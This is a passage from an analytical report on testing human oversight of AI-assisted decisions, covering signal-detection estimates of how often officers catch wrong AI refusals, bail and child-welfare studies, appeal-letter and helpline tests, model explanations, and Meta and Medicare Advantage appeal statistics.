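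A catch rate of 15% could mean that officers can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones, or that they can but seldom act on it. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each file arouses some level of suspicion in the officer. Suspicion is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for right recommendations and a higher mean, called d′ (d-prime), for wrong ones. The officer overrides the recommendation whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold k.

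Only 0.625% of right recommendations exceeded the threshold. In a normal curve, that share lies more than 2.50 standard deviations above the average, so k = 2.50. Of the wrong recommendations, 15% exceeded it, which puts the threshold 1.04 standard deviations above their average, so k − d′ = 1.04. It follows that:

d′ = 2.50 − 1.04 = 1.46

If officers couldn't tell wrong recommendations from right ones, d′ would be 0. With a d′ of 1.46, an officer shown one of each side by side and asked which was wrong would answer correctly about 85% of the time. So officers notice far more errors than their overrides suggest.

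The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = k − d′/2 = 2.50 − 0.73 = 1.77

A criterion of 0 favours neither answer, and 1.77 is a strong lean towards agreeing with the AI. The level of suspicion at that threshold is about 13 times as common among wrong recommendations as among right ones (e raised to the power c × d′). In live work, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by about 6.3 to 1, so when a file is only just suspicious enough to override, the odds are about 2 to 1 that the recommendation is wrong. In effect, officers override only when they have reason to be at least two-thirds sure that the AI has made a mistake.

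That would make sense if approving someone who doesn't qualify were twice as bad as refusing someone who does. Most people would say the wrong refusal is worse. If it is five times as bad as a wrong approval, officers should override whenever the chance that a recommended refusal is wrong exceeds one in six. The table shows how different thresholds would affect the agency's 10,000 recommended refusals if d′ stayed at 1.46.

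| Threshold | Wrong refusals caught, of 1,375 | Right refusals reversed, of 8,625 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the test | 210 (15%) | 50 (0.6%) |
| Both mistakes equally bad | 410 (30%) | 200 (2.3%) |
| A wrong refusal five times as bad | 990 (72%) | 1,620 (19%) |
| Enough to meet the 80% pass mark | 1,100 (80%) | 2,310 (27%) |

Telling officers to be more sceptical could therefore get the agency to its pass mark, but it would also lead to about 2,310 wrong approvals. To catch 80% without reversing more right refusals than now, officers would need a d′ of about 3.3, and telling them to be more sceptical won't achieve that. According to Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, the relevant information has to be available, staff have to notice it, and they have to interpret it correctly. A screen that shows which months the wages cover would help with the first two.

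The estimate of d′ is rough because it depends heavily on three wrong rejections. The interval for that rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.8%, which would put d′ between 1.1 and 1.8 even if the 15% were exact. With no wrong rejections, the formula gives no finite value, and the usual fix is to add half a case to each count and one to each total. Pooling 20 officers with different thresholds also tends to give a lower d′ than most of them have individually.

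### When professionals get bad advice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most experiments on oversight for using artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. Two studies come closer to ordinary decisions, but neither cleanly tests whether people catch errors.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. A third had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and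 warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI to the same extent. Without AI, they had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic one it turned into discrimination against women. Yet even when either AI rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. An auditor who saw such frequent disagreement in live records might well have concluded that human oversight was working.

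However, the generic AI predicted applicants' performance better than the fair one did, at least on the data the researchers had, so it was unfair but not mistaken in the ordinary sense. Participants earned more if they chose applicants who performed well, which gave them a financial reason to follow the generic AI's recommendations. The experiment is therefore limited evidence of whether people catch factual errors, though real employers face the same temptation. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

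The other study examined an accidental technical fault. In August 2016, a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using a tool that scores the risk to a child from 1 to 20. Staff decide whether to investigate each report, but they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-risk cases. The fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 referrals to see whether staff had followed the wrong scores.

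Staff investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool flagged as highest-risk and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, so they overrode 34% of all such flags and 43% of the mistaken ones. Treated as a seeded-error test, that gives a d′ of about 0.24. But this is unfair to staff because the 34% includes the mistaken flags, and there can be good reasons not to investigate a correctly flagged case, such as a recent investigation.

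Staff did much better when the tool displayed too low a score. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

It may have helped that staff had heard the call, could open the original records with the correct data, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The housing officers have only the file, and new recruits will never have worked without the AI. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and "right" meant only the score the model should have displayed.

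De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised field trial of how staff respond to wrong recommendations would not be ethically feasible. Test files avoid that problem because they don't involve real applicants, but they can't reproduce cues such as the fear in a caller's voice.

### Whether overrides make decisions worse

Encouraging staff to override the AI is a bad idea if they are usually wrong when they do. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from American bail hearings, where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but can ignore both.

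*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. A lenient judge will release more people who later miss court or are arrested again, even if that judge assesses risk extremely well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. They couldn't observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, but because courts there assign judges more or less at random, the researchers could use lenient judges' records to help estimate this.

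Overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random choice. Angelova and colleagues also cite research in which hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar in the algorithm's data. They differed in their use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. Worse judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

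*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In 1,891 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw a risk assessment that recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of the cases where the judge did not see it and in about 24% of those where the judge did.

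Like Angelova and colleagues, the researchers could not know how a person held to cash bail would have behaved without it. But because assignment was random, the two groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases more of those people in one group, the judge must be imposing needless bail on fewer of them. The researchers can therefore work out the difference in mistakes between the groups, but not the total in each.

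Seeing the assessment didn't make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate, and the judge's overrides weren't reliably correct. But following the assessment every time would have led to more needless cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge clearly did better than the assessment alone if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. Below that ratio, the data don't clearly show which did better. These are interim results from one county.

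So whether overrides help depends on the algorithm and on who is overriding it. Bail is also unusually hard for humans because a judge has to predict what someone will do, whereas eligibility for housing support is mostly a matter of fact. An officer who finds that a job ended in March has better information than the AI and doesn't need statistical skill to use it. The agency's own overrides were right in 150 of 200 cases.

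The objection still rules out rewarding officers for frequent overrides. A seeded-error test can add points for correct overrides and subtract points for incorrect ones, because it includes right recommendations as well as wrong ones. Suppose the agency tries two new screens on 600 test files each. With the first, officers catch 30 of the 120 wrong refusals and reverse 4 of the 480 right ones. With the second, they catch 45 and reverse 150. The second produces almost six times as many overrides and a higher catch rate. But if a wrong refusal is five times as bad as a wrong approval, the first scores 146 (5 × 30 − 4) and the second only 75 (5 × 45 − 150). The agency should set that weight before the test, because a high enough weight would give the second screen the better score.

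### Comparing remedies

The remedy with the most direct support is making people decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion. As a group, the three methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. The participants were volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so it is hard to know how tired officers with a backlog would respond.

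Officers at the housing agency who recorded a provisional decision before seeing the AI's recommendation still abandoned 26 of 40 correct judgements when the AI contradicted them, so deciding first isn't enough there either. They might keep more of their correct judgements if they had to name the fact in the file that changed their mind.

Language models can argue for their answers, which creates new risks and possible new remedies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people checking answers from a model that is usually right. In one, some participants had to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. In the other, participants could check GPT-4's claims online, and the same model gave some of them guidance on how to do so. The paper concludes that giving people meaningful help with this checking is "non-trivial". GPT-4 is also far weaker than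 the models of late 2026, whose remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so an agency should test either method on its own system before relying on it.

Another approach is to show staff the AI's advice only when it tends to help. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the best such rule for the Dane County judge was to provide the assessment only for people with many risk factors, which would have lowered the share of wrong decisions by about one percentage point. Improving the AI itself did more in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where the fair version removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

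None of this addresses the fear of blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change how much blame a decision-maker risks, much as they seem to have done for the Polish clerks. The effect isn't universal. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, finds at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far. But Albright's explanation fits the housing officers' high threshold, and protecting officers from blame for honest mistakes is inexpensive. The agency could tell half of its officers in writing that no override with a recorded reason will count against them, then run the seeded-error test on both halves.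 With about 120 wrong recommendations in each half, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 15% to 30%.

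## Testing whether affected people can find out and appeal

The housing agency's officers let through almost nine in ten of the AI's wrong refusals, so most of the people the agency wrongly refuses can only get help by appealing. The agency wrongly refuses about 1,225 people a year, and 294 of them appeal and win. To find out what stops the rest, an auditor can follow the steps a refused applicant has to take. The applicant must learn that the agency has made a decision and that AI played a part in it, understand the reason, find out where to appeal, appeal in time, and send in her evidence.

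In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller name lack of notice, poor explanations and too little information about appeals as direct barriers to contesting a decision. Even if four in five people got through each of the five steps, only about a third would get through them all (0.8⁵, or 33%).

### Checking the letters

The auditor should sample from the list of refusals rather than the file of letters, because the file won't include letters the agency never sent. For each sampled refusal, the auditor should check the date, address, language and contents of the letter as sent, not the template. If 59 randomly drawn refusals all have a proper letter, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all refusals lack one. People who need help with the rent may move often, so it's worth checking returned post and phoning some recipients to ask whether the letter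 came.

Landau and colleagues want agencies to tell people when an automated process has wholly or partly decided their case. A notice that says "We use digital tools to process applications" would pass a simple check for disclosure, but few readers would realize from it that a model had recommended refusing them. Asking readers who or what made the decision is a better test.

The auditor also compares the reason in each letter with the log. If officers pick reasons from a list of stock phrases, "income above the limit" may be the closest phrase rather than the actual reason, and an applicant who disproves it will have wasted her appeal.

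Some people lose out without getting a letter, such as those who don't apply because the agency's online eligibility checker discouraged them. The auditor can run the checker with invented details and see whether the final screen states that the result is not a decision and that anyone may still apply.

### Testing whether readers understand the reason

People can't challenge a reason they are never given. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) describes how seven Houston teachers lost their contracts because of an algorithm that scored their performance. They successfully argued that they lacked the information to meaningfully challenge the decision. The company behind the algorithm had treated its equations, source code and decision rules as trade secrets.

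Even a detailed letter may be useless to a recipient who can't understand it. An American court ruling that Landau and colleagues cite requires written notice to be "in terms comprehensible to the claimant". An auditor can test this with people who resemble the agency's applicants. Each reader gets a letter refusing an invented tenant and a short description of her, which mentions that her second job ended in March. The auditor then asks what the agency decided, which fact in the letter is wrong, what the tenant should do about it, and by when. Asking whether the letter was clear is not enough, because people who have misunderstood a letter don't know that they have.

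The auditor requires 90% of readers to find the wrong fact and know what to do next. A random sample of 29 readers is enough if all of them do both. Readers in a test are probably calmer than people who have just lost their rent support, so a narrow pass isn't very reassuring.

To support a challenge, an explanation has to connect the reason to a fact, the fact to its source, and the source to whatever would disprove it. According to Landau and colleagues, people should be able to tell from the notice what they must present to contest the decision. For the tenant, the central paragraph might read:

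> Your income was above the limit of £1,900 a month. We counted £1,450 from your main job and £620 from a second job. Both figures come from tax records up to March. If either job has ended, send us a final payslip or a letter from the employer.

She could spot the mistake in a few seconds and would know which document to look for. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also recommends short, plain-language letters for decisions with serious consequences. The agency could test whether the new wording helps by giving half of the test readers its present letter and the other half a version with this paragraph.

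### Why an explanation of the model rarely proves a mistake

Some organisations would rather explain their model than list the data. Researchers have developed several tools for explaining models, and Freiesleben and colleagues examine three.

- A **counterfactual** is a small change to the application that would have changed the result.
- **LIME** estimates how each input pushes the result up or down for cases close to this one.
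- An **anchor** is a set of conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same result for similar cases.

People compare these explanations with their own rules of thumb, such as that very similar applicants should get the same answer and that asking for a bigger loan shouldn't help. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on public data about 1,000 German loan applicants and found that it rejected one applicant for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. People would naturally conclude that the rejection was a mistake.

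But the mistake may be in the other decision. Suppose that each applicant has a true probability of repaying, and that the bank should approve anyone above 0.5. Its model is faulty and doubles the probability of everyone below that. An applicant with a true probability of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40, and the bank rejects her. Her neighbour, at 0.26, gets 0.52 and a loan. She can point to someone almost identical whom the bank approved, and she is right that the model has made an error. However, the error is the neighbour's loan, and her own rejection is correct. (This is a lightly altered version of a counterexample in the paper.)

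Anchors have the same weakness. In the German data, one simple model rejected all 83 training applicants who had a certain kind of current account and wanted a loan for longer than 31.5 months. Ten of them had enough savings to be approved under a plausible rule of thumb. If that rule is right, the model misjudged someone in the group, but a rejected applicant can't tell from the anchor whether it misjudged her. LIME establishes even less, because a nearby estimate can be inaccurate without making any decision wrong.

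All of this assumes that the applicant's rule of thumb is correct, and often it isn't. A bank may treat two otherwise identical applicants, aged 17 and 18, differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

### Three kinds of evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues then describe evidence that should persuade an organisation to reverse a decision by its own standards.

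Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so a bank could easily have ended up with an equally good model that decides some cases differently. Suppose it trains 100 such models, and 40 would approve a particular applicant while 60 would reject her. Whichever decision is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so a bank that picks one at random has at least a 40% chance of misjudging her, provided its data about her are correct.

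This is the weakest of the three kinds. The smaller share cannot exceed half, and it measures how unreliable the bank's way of choosing a model is for people like her, not how likely her own rejection is to be wrong. If 95 of the 100 models would approve her and the bank uses one of the other five, the guaranteed chance of error is only 5%, although her complaint looks much stronger. Disagreement between models is a good reason for a person to decide the case from scratch, but I would hesitate to reverse a decision on that basis alone.

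Some decisions are wrong because the input data is wrong, as with the tenant's old job. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant because its file on her contains a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If she can prove this, and the bank's model approves her once the judgment is removed, the bank can't defend the rejection without questioning its model. To show this, she needs to see the data and have some way to rerun the model with corrected values.

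Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find such errors. Huang and Grote imagine a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its figure for her debt-to-income ratio is out of date. If the bank told her that a lower ratio would have got her approved, she could work out that hers was already lower and discover the error. But dozens of other counterfactuals may also be true, and the bank could send her any of them. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it's right.

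**Decisive facts that the model did not use.** The paper's example is a student who can answer an accusation of cheating with drafts and handwritten notes. A similar case in lending is an applicant whose income fell during parental leave but who has a signed agreement to return to full pay next month. The model has no field for the agreement, so its answer may be right for the data it had but wrong given everything the bank now knows. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker with more evidence makes, on average, no more mistakes than one with less.

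Rerunning the model won't help this applicant, because the model can't take the agreement into account. She has to convince a person, and that person needs the authority to override the model's answer and a way to receive the document.

To provide all this evidence, the bank would have to train extra models, reveal something about how its system works, and read whatever people send in. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge these burdens, but reply that the right to contest is meaningless without such evidence, and that an organisation unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. The second kind of evidence would take little extra work, since the bank already has the data on file.

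### Enough for a review, or enough to win

In their August 2026 paper, Huang and Grote require only information that can start a review, which they call the triggering standard. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that warrants reversing the decision, which meets the stricter overturn standard. This partly explains why the two papers treat counterfactuals differently. The rejected applicant who would have been approved for a slightly larger loan has shown that something is wrong with the model near her case, which may be enough for a review even though it can't get her the loan.

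The papers also disagree about how the two sides behave. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that an honest applicant and the bank both want the right answer, and leave conflicts of interest to future work. Huang and Grote see contestation as adversarial and warn that the organisation could choose one of the many true counterfactuals that reveals nothing embarrassing.

Another difference is that Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside to concentrate on factual accuracy, while Huang and Grote count it as a ground for contesting a decision, as with the candidate who would have got an interview if he were white. But checking one counterfactual isn't enough to rule out discrimination. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. With two characteristics there are three combinations of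 changes to check, and with five there are 31, even if each characteristic has only one alternative.

Despite these differences, both papers recommend letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. The number is limited because someone with unlimited questions could reconstruct the model or extract private information from it. Huang and Grote add that most people won't know what to ask, and suggest giving them a caseworker to help.

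An auditor can use the two standards to examine appeals that never got a review. If the agency won't reopen a file until the tenant proves that her job ended, it is applying the overturn standard too early. Her statement that the job ended, together with wage records that stop in March, should be enough for the agency to review the file.

### Trying the route

Sometimes there is no appeal process to test. Pursuit reports that when the UK's exam regulator used an algorithm to set students' grades in 2020, a major criticism was that students had no way to appeal. If a process does exist, the auditor can send people to try it, as the New York State Comptroller's staff did with the city's helpline.

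The callers need case numbers, so the audit team adds fictitious refused applicants to the agency's system. Their records carry the same hidden marker that kept the seeded-error files away from real payments. Each caller says that the agency refused her application and got her income wrong. The calls take place at different times of day, and some callers speak the language poorly. Senior managers know about the test, but the people answering the phones don't know which calls belong to it. The auditor decides beforehand that a call succeeds if, within 45 minutes, the caller reaches someone who can reopen the case.

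At the agency, 12 of 30 callers (40%) succeed. The Wilson interval is about 25% to 58%, so even at the upper end about four in ten callers would fail. Of the other 18, eight are still on hold after 45 minutes, four reach a department that handles only payments, and six are advised to apply again. A new application does not replace an appeal, because even if it succeeded, the tenant might lose the months she had already missed.

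The auditor also checks whether people have enough time to appeal. Suppose the agency allows 30 days from the date printed on the letter. If printing and delivery take nine days, the tenant has 21 days to respond, and her former employer may need two weeks to send proof that she no longer works there. The auditor can compare the printed dates with the mailing log and count the appeals that the agency rejected as late. A rush of appeals in the last few days, followed by many late ones, suggests that the deadline is excluding people who wanted to appeal.

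Landau and colleagues want appeal processes to work equally well for people of different cultures, languages, education levels and incomes. To check this, the auditor asks several people to complete the whole process, including someone who uses a screen reader, someone who has only a phone, and an adviser acting for a client. Automated accessibility scans will find an unlabelled button, but may not detect that the form logs people out while they look for a payslip.

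Comparing appeal rates between groups can reveal barriers that nobody thought to test. The agency's overall rate of 5% could combine 6% among people who read the letter's language well and 1% among everyone else. The gap could mean that the second group faces a barrier, or that a smaller share of the refusals in that group was wrong. The panel would have to re-decide some refusals from each group to find out.

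Landau and colleagues also recommend testing appeal features on realistic cases before an agency launches a system, and again after any significant change. The callers' scripts and test files can be reused for these tests.

### Meta's appeal forms

An appeal form is of little use if users can't explain the problem on it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove their content or suspend their account. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced a preliminary finding that Meta did not let Facebook and Instagram users do this effectively. EUbusiness reported that the appeal process did not appear to let users provide explanations or supporting evidence. For example, someone whose Facebook page Meta had blocked could not attach a document proving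 they owned it.

The European Commission made Meta's proposed changes legally binding on 30 November 2026, according to its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. People who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has four months to make the changes, so users may have to wait until the end of March 2027.

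The Commission closed this part of the case without making its preliminary finding final. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that, according to the Commission, the closure does not mean it has found Meta compliant. The Commission can open new proceedings, but it has none under way on Meta's content moderation or complaint routes.

Letting users add text and three attachments to an appeal would satisfy a procedural test, but whether this changes anything depends on what Meta does with the files. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the NGO Repro Uncensored, has asked Meta who will review the evidence and how much automation will be involved. Ströbele Romero writes that Meta apparently already uses automation in handling complaints. An auditor with access to the logs could submit test appeals with attachments and check whether a person opened them.

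In this case, reporting illegal content on the two platforms took between 11 and 20 clicks, and the Commission objected that many users gave up along the way. The number of clicks will fall to two. An auditor can just as easily count the clicks in an appeal form and use the server logs to find the page where most people leave.

### Asking people why they did not appeal

Social media users have described similar obstacles in surveys. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a study by Myers West in which 230 users had appealed against a platform's decision and 245 had not. Some of the 245 did not know how to appeal, and others expected no reply. Users who did appeal complained that they got no instructions and sometimes no response.

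The housing agency's auditor surveys people who did not appeal, and 400 answer.

| Main reason for not appealing | People surveyed | Share | Estimate for all 9,310 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know they could | 220 | 55% | 5,120 |
| Thought it hopeless or too costly | 100 | 25% | 2,330 |
| Accepted the decision | 80 | 20% | 1,860 |

Suppose the earlier check found that all 59 letters had a paragraph about appeals on the back of the second page. The agency has formally notified everyone, but more than half of the people who didn't appeal don't know that they could have.

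The auditor would pass the agency only if the appeal route put off no more than 10% of people with good cases, or about 122 of the 1,225. About 931 of them never appealed. If their reasons resembled those of the people surveyed, 80% of the 931, or about 745, did not know about appeals or thought an appeal wasn't worth it. That would be 61% of all the people with good cases. People with good cases may have different reasons, but for the agency to pass, about 87% of the 931 would have to have accepted the refusal, compared with 20% of the people surveyed.

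The auditor should ask an open question before offering any list of reasons, since "I didn't know I could" is an easy box to tick. The interviewers shouldn't work for the agency, because people who hope to apply again may not want to criticise it. People who have lost their homes are the hardest to reach and may have had the best cases, so the auditor should report how many people never answered and try to contact some of them in person. It would be unfair to tell 220 people about a right to appeal that has just expired, so the agency should agree in advance to accept late appeals from anyone in the survey.

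Not all of the 220 would have appealed if they had known they could. To find out how many would, the agency could text information about appeals to a random half of the people it refuses next month, then compare how many in each half appeal. The 100 who thought an appeal was hopeless or too much effort need a different approach. They probably underestimated their chances, since 60% of decided appeals succeed, but the test calls suggest they were right about the effort.

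### Which reviews people consider fair

People are also more likely to appeal if they expect a fair hearing. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked participants to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part in the review, and a quick result. They wanted someone to understand their situation fully. Many also judged a process by how likely it was to produce a favourable outcome.

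*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 267 people and an imaginary loan application. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the preference for human reviewers, because a reviewer can listen to the applicant, while a person who supervises an algorithm may never hear from her. Both studies used imagined decisions, though, and someone facing eviction may care much more about speed.

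Human review also costs more than the other options. Many submissions to a 2019 Australian consultation on AI ethics emphasised the need for it, but Pursuit warns that the work could be far too much for a team of people. The agency receives only 490 appeals a year, but it would receive more than ten times as many if everyone who didn't know about appeals made one.

An auditor can ask people who have appealed whether they had a chance to explain themselves and whether the reviewer understood their case. The auditor should analyze the answers of those who won and those who lost separately, since people tend to approve of a process that gave them what they wanted.

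People may give a high score for fairness to a decision that is wrong. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites research in which people accepted even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authority explained them clearly. That is welcome if the decision is right, but a courteous, well-written letter may also persuade someone to accept a wrong refusal. If the 80 people who accepted the agency's decision were typical of those who didn't appeal, the agency had wrongly refused about eight of them. The auditor should therefore show all 80 the data that the agency used and ask whether any of it is out of date.

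## Testing whether appeals reach the right result

The housing agency's appeal route deters most people with a good case, but 490 refused applicants a year complete an appeal, and 294 of them win. An auditor still has to find out whether reviewers decided correctly for the 294 who won and the 196 who lost. The 60% overturn rate can't show this, and it is also a poor guide to how many of the agency's refusals were wrong.

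### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

People choose whether to appeal, and someone who knows that the agency has made a mistake has more reason to bother. Suppose for now that reviewers decided all 490 appeals correctly. Then 24% of the roughly 1,225 wrongly refused people appealed (294), compared with 2.3% of the 8,575 rightly refused people (196). If e is the share of refusals that are wrong, a is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and b is the share of rightly refused people who appeal, then:

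overturn rate = e × a ÷ (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

At the agency, e is 12.5%, and the formula gives an overturn rate of 60%. Better letters could lower that rate even if the agency's refusals stayed the same. If the letters doubled a to 48% and raised b to 10%, the agency would reverse 588 wrong refusals instead of 294, but its overturn rate would fall to 41%. A manager who took a high overturn rate as a sign that appeals work would think the new letters had failed.

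An appeal can also succeed because the reviewer has evidence the officer never had. If the tenant sends a final payslip from her old job, it shows that the refusal was wrong, but the officer may have had no way of knowing. If her hours were cut after the refusal and the agency approves her from the date of the cut, it may record the refusal as overturned in its statistics, even though the refusal was right when the officer made it.

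Some organisations may grant appeals because reviewing them costs more than paying. If checking a £60 claim takes an hour of a doctor's time, an insurer saves money by paying everyone who complains, whether or not their claim is valid. It also has little reason to stop refusing such claims, since most people won't complain.

Both high and low overturn rates therefore have innocent and damning explanations.

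| Overturn rate | Innocent explanation | Damning explanation | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | People send evidence that the officer couldn't have had | The original file already showed that they qualified | Decide won appeals again, using only the original file |
| High | Only people with strong cases appeal | Most refusals are wrong, including those nobody appeals | Decide a random sample of unappealed refusals again |
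| High | Reviewers examine each case and find real mistakes | The organisation pays anyone who complains | Decide won appeals again on all the evidence, and check what reviewers opened |
| Low | Most refusals are right | Reviewers repeat the first decision | Decide lost appeals again |
| Low | Appealing is easy, so people with weak cases try it too | People with strong cases give up first | Compare appeal rates among rightly and wrongly refused people |

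The agency's auditor draws 50 won appeals and 50 lost ones at random, mixes them, and gives them to the panel that re-decided the unappealed refusals. The panel agrees that all 50 winners qualified. Up to about 6% of the 294 winners could have won without qualifying, but the agency clearly isn't paying everyone who complains. For 35 of the 50 winners, the original file already contained proof that they qualified. The other 15 won because of documents they sent with their appeals. Most successful appeals therefore resulted from mistakes that a careful officer would have avoided.

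### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

The private insurers in Medicare Advantage must report how often they refuse to authorise care in advance and how often they reverse those refusals. The health policy research group KFF analysed the figures for 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly.

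Insurers therefore reversed about 9.3% of all denials (0.115 × 0.807), or about 380,000. Another 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. Even if every appeal reached the right result, the appeal data are consistent with any share of wrong denials from 9.3%, if every unchallenged denial was correct, to 97.8%, if all of them were wrong.

KFF says the many successful appeals raise questions about the original denials, but it also says the first requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the care. An auditor would want to know how often documents were missing. If doctors keep leaving out the same document, the insurer could ask for it before denying the request, and the patient would not have to wait for an appeal.

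Since 2026, insurers have also had to post some of these figures on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collects the first set, which covers 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 7.7% | 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | Insurers don't have to publish this |
| Appeals that succeeded | 80.7% | 67%, standard requests only |
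| Insurers covered | Those reporting to the federal regulator | The six largest, with 69% of enrolment |
| How KFF combined them | Added up all requests | Averaged, giving more weight to insurers with more members |

The two sets of figures can differ even if insurers did not become stricter in 2025 and appeals did not become harder to win. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8% of them, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If each had 100 members, UnitedHealth would deny about 13 of 100 requests, and Elevance about 13 of 300. Adding up all the requests gives a denial rate of 6.4%, but weighting each insurer's rate by membership, as the 2025 method does, gives 8.5%. UnitedHealth is the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, so the 2025 method gives its high denial rate more weight.

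The overturn rates have the same problem. The 2024 figure gives more weight to insurers that receive many appeals, and the 2025 figure to those with many members. Insurers may also have counted different levels of appeal in 2025, because the regulator seems not to have advised them to include all levels, internal and external, until early 2026. And since insurers can publish percentages without the counts, one that reports approving 0% of appeals may have rejected them all or received none.

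Both series combine denials in which AI played a part with denials in which it didn't, so they can't show whether AI made decisions more or less accurate. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many of certain requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. That would allow a comparison, but it could be misleading if insurers use AI for the simplest requests and leave the difficult ones to doctors.

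Appeal success rates also vary by type of care. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, 28.7% of first-level appeals against such refusals succeeded in 2022, but the rate was 63.9% for medical equipment and 22.2% for certain outpatient hospital services. An organisation's overall rate can therefore rise or fall because the mix of care under appeal has changed.

### Nursing care, where nearly every appeal succeeds

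The Inspector General of the US health department has since published figures for particular types of care. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, usually after a hospital stay. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of these requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

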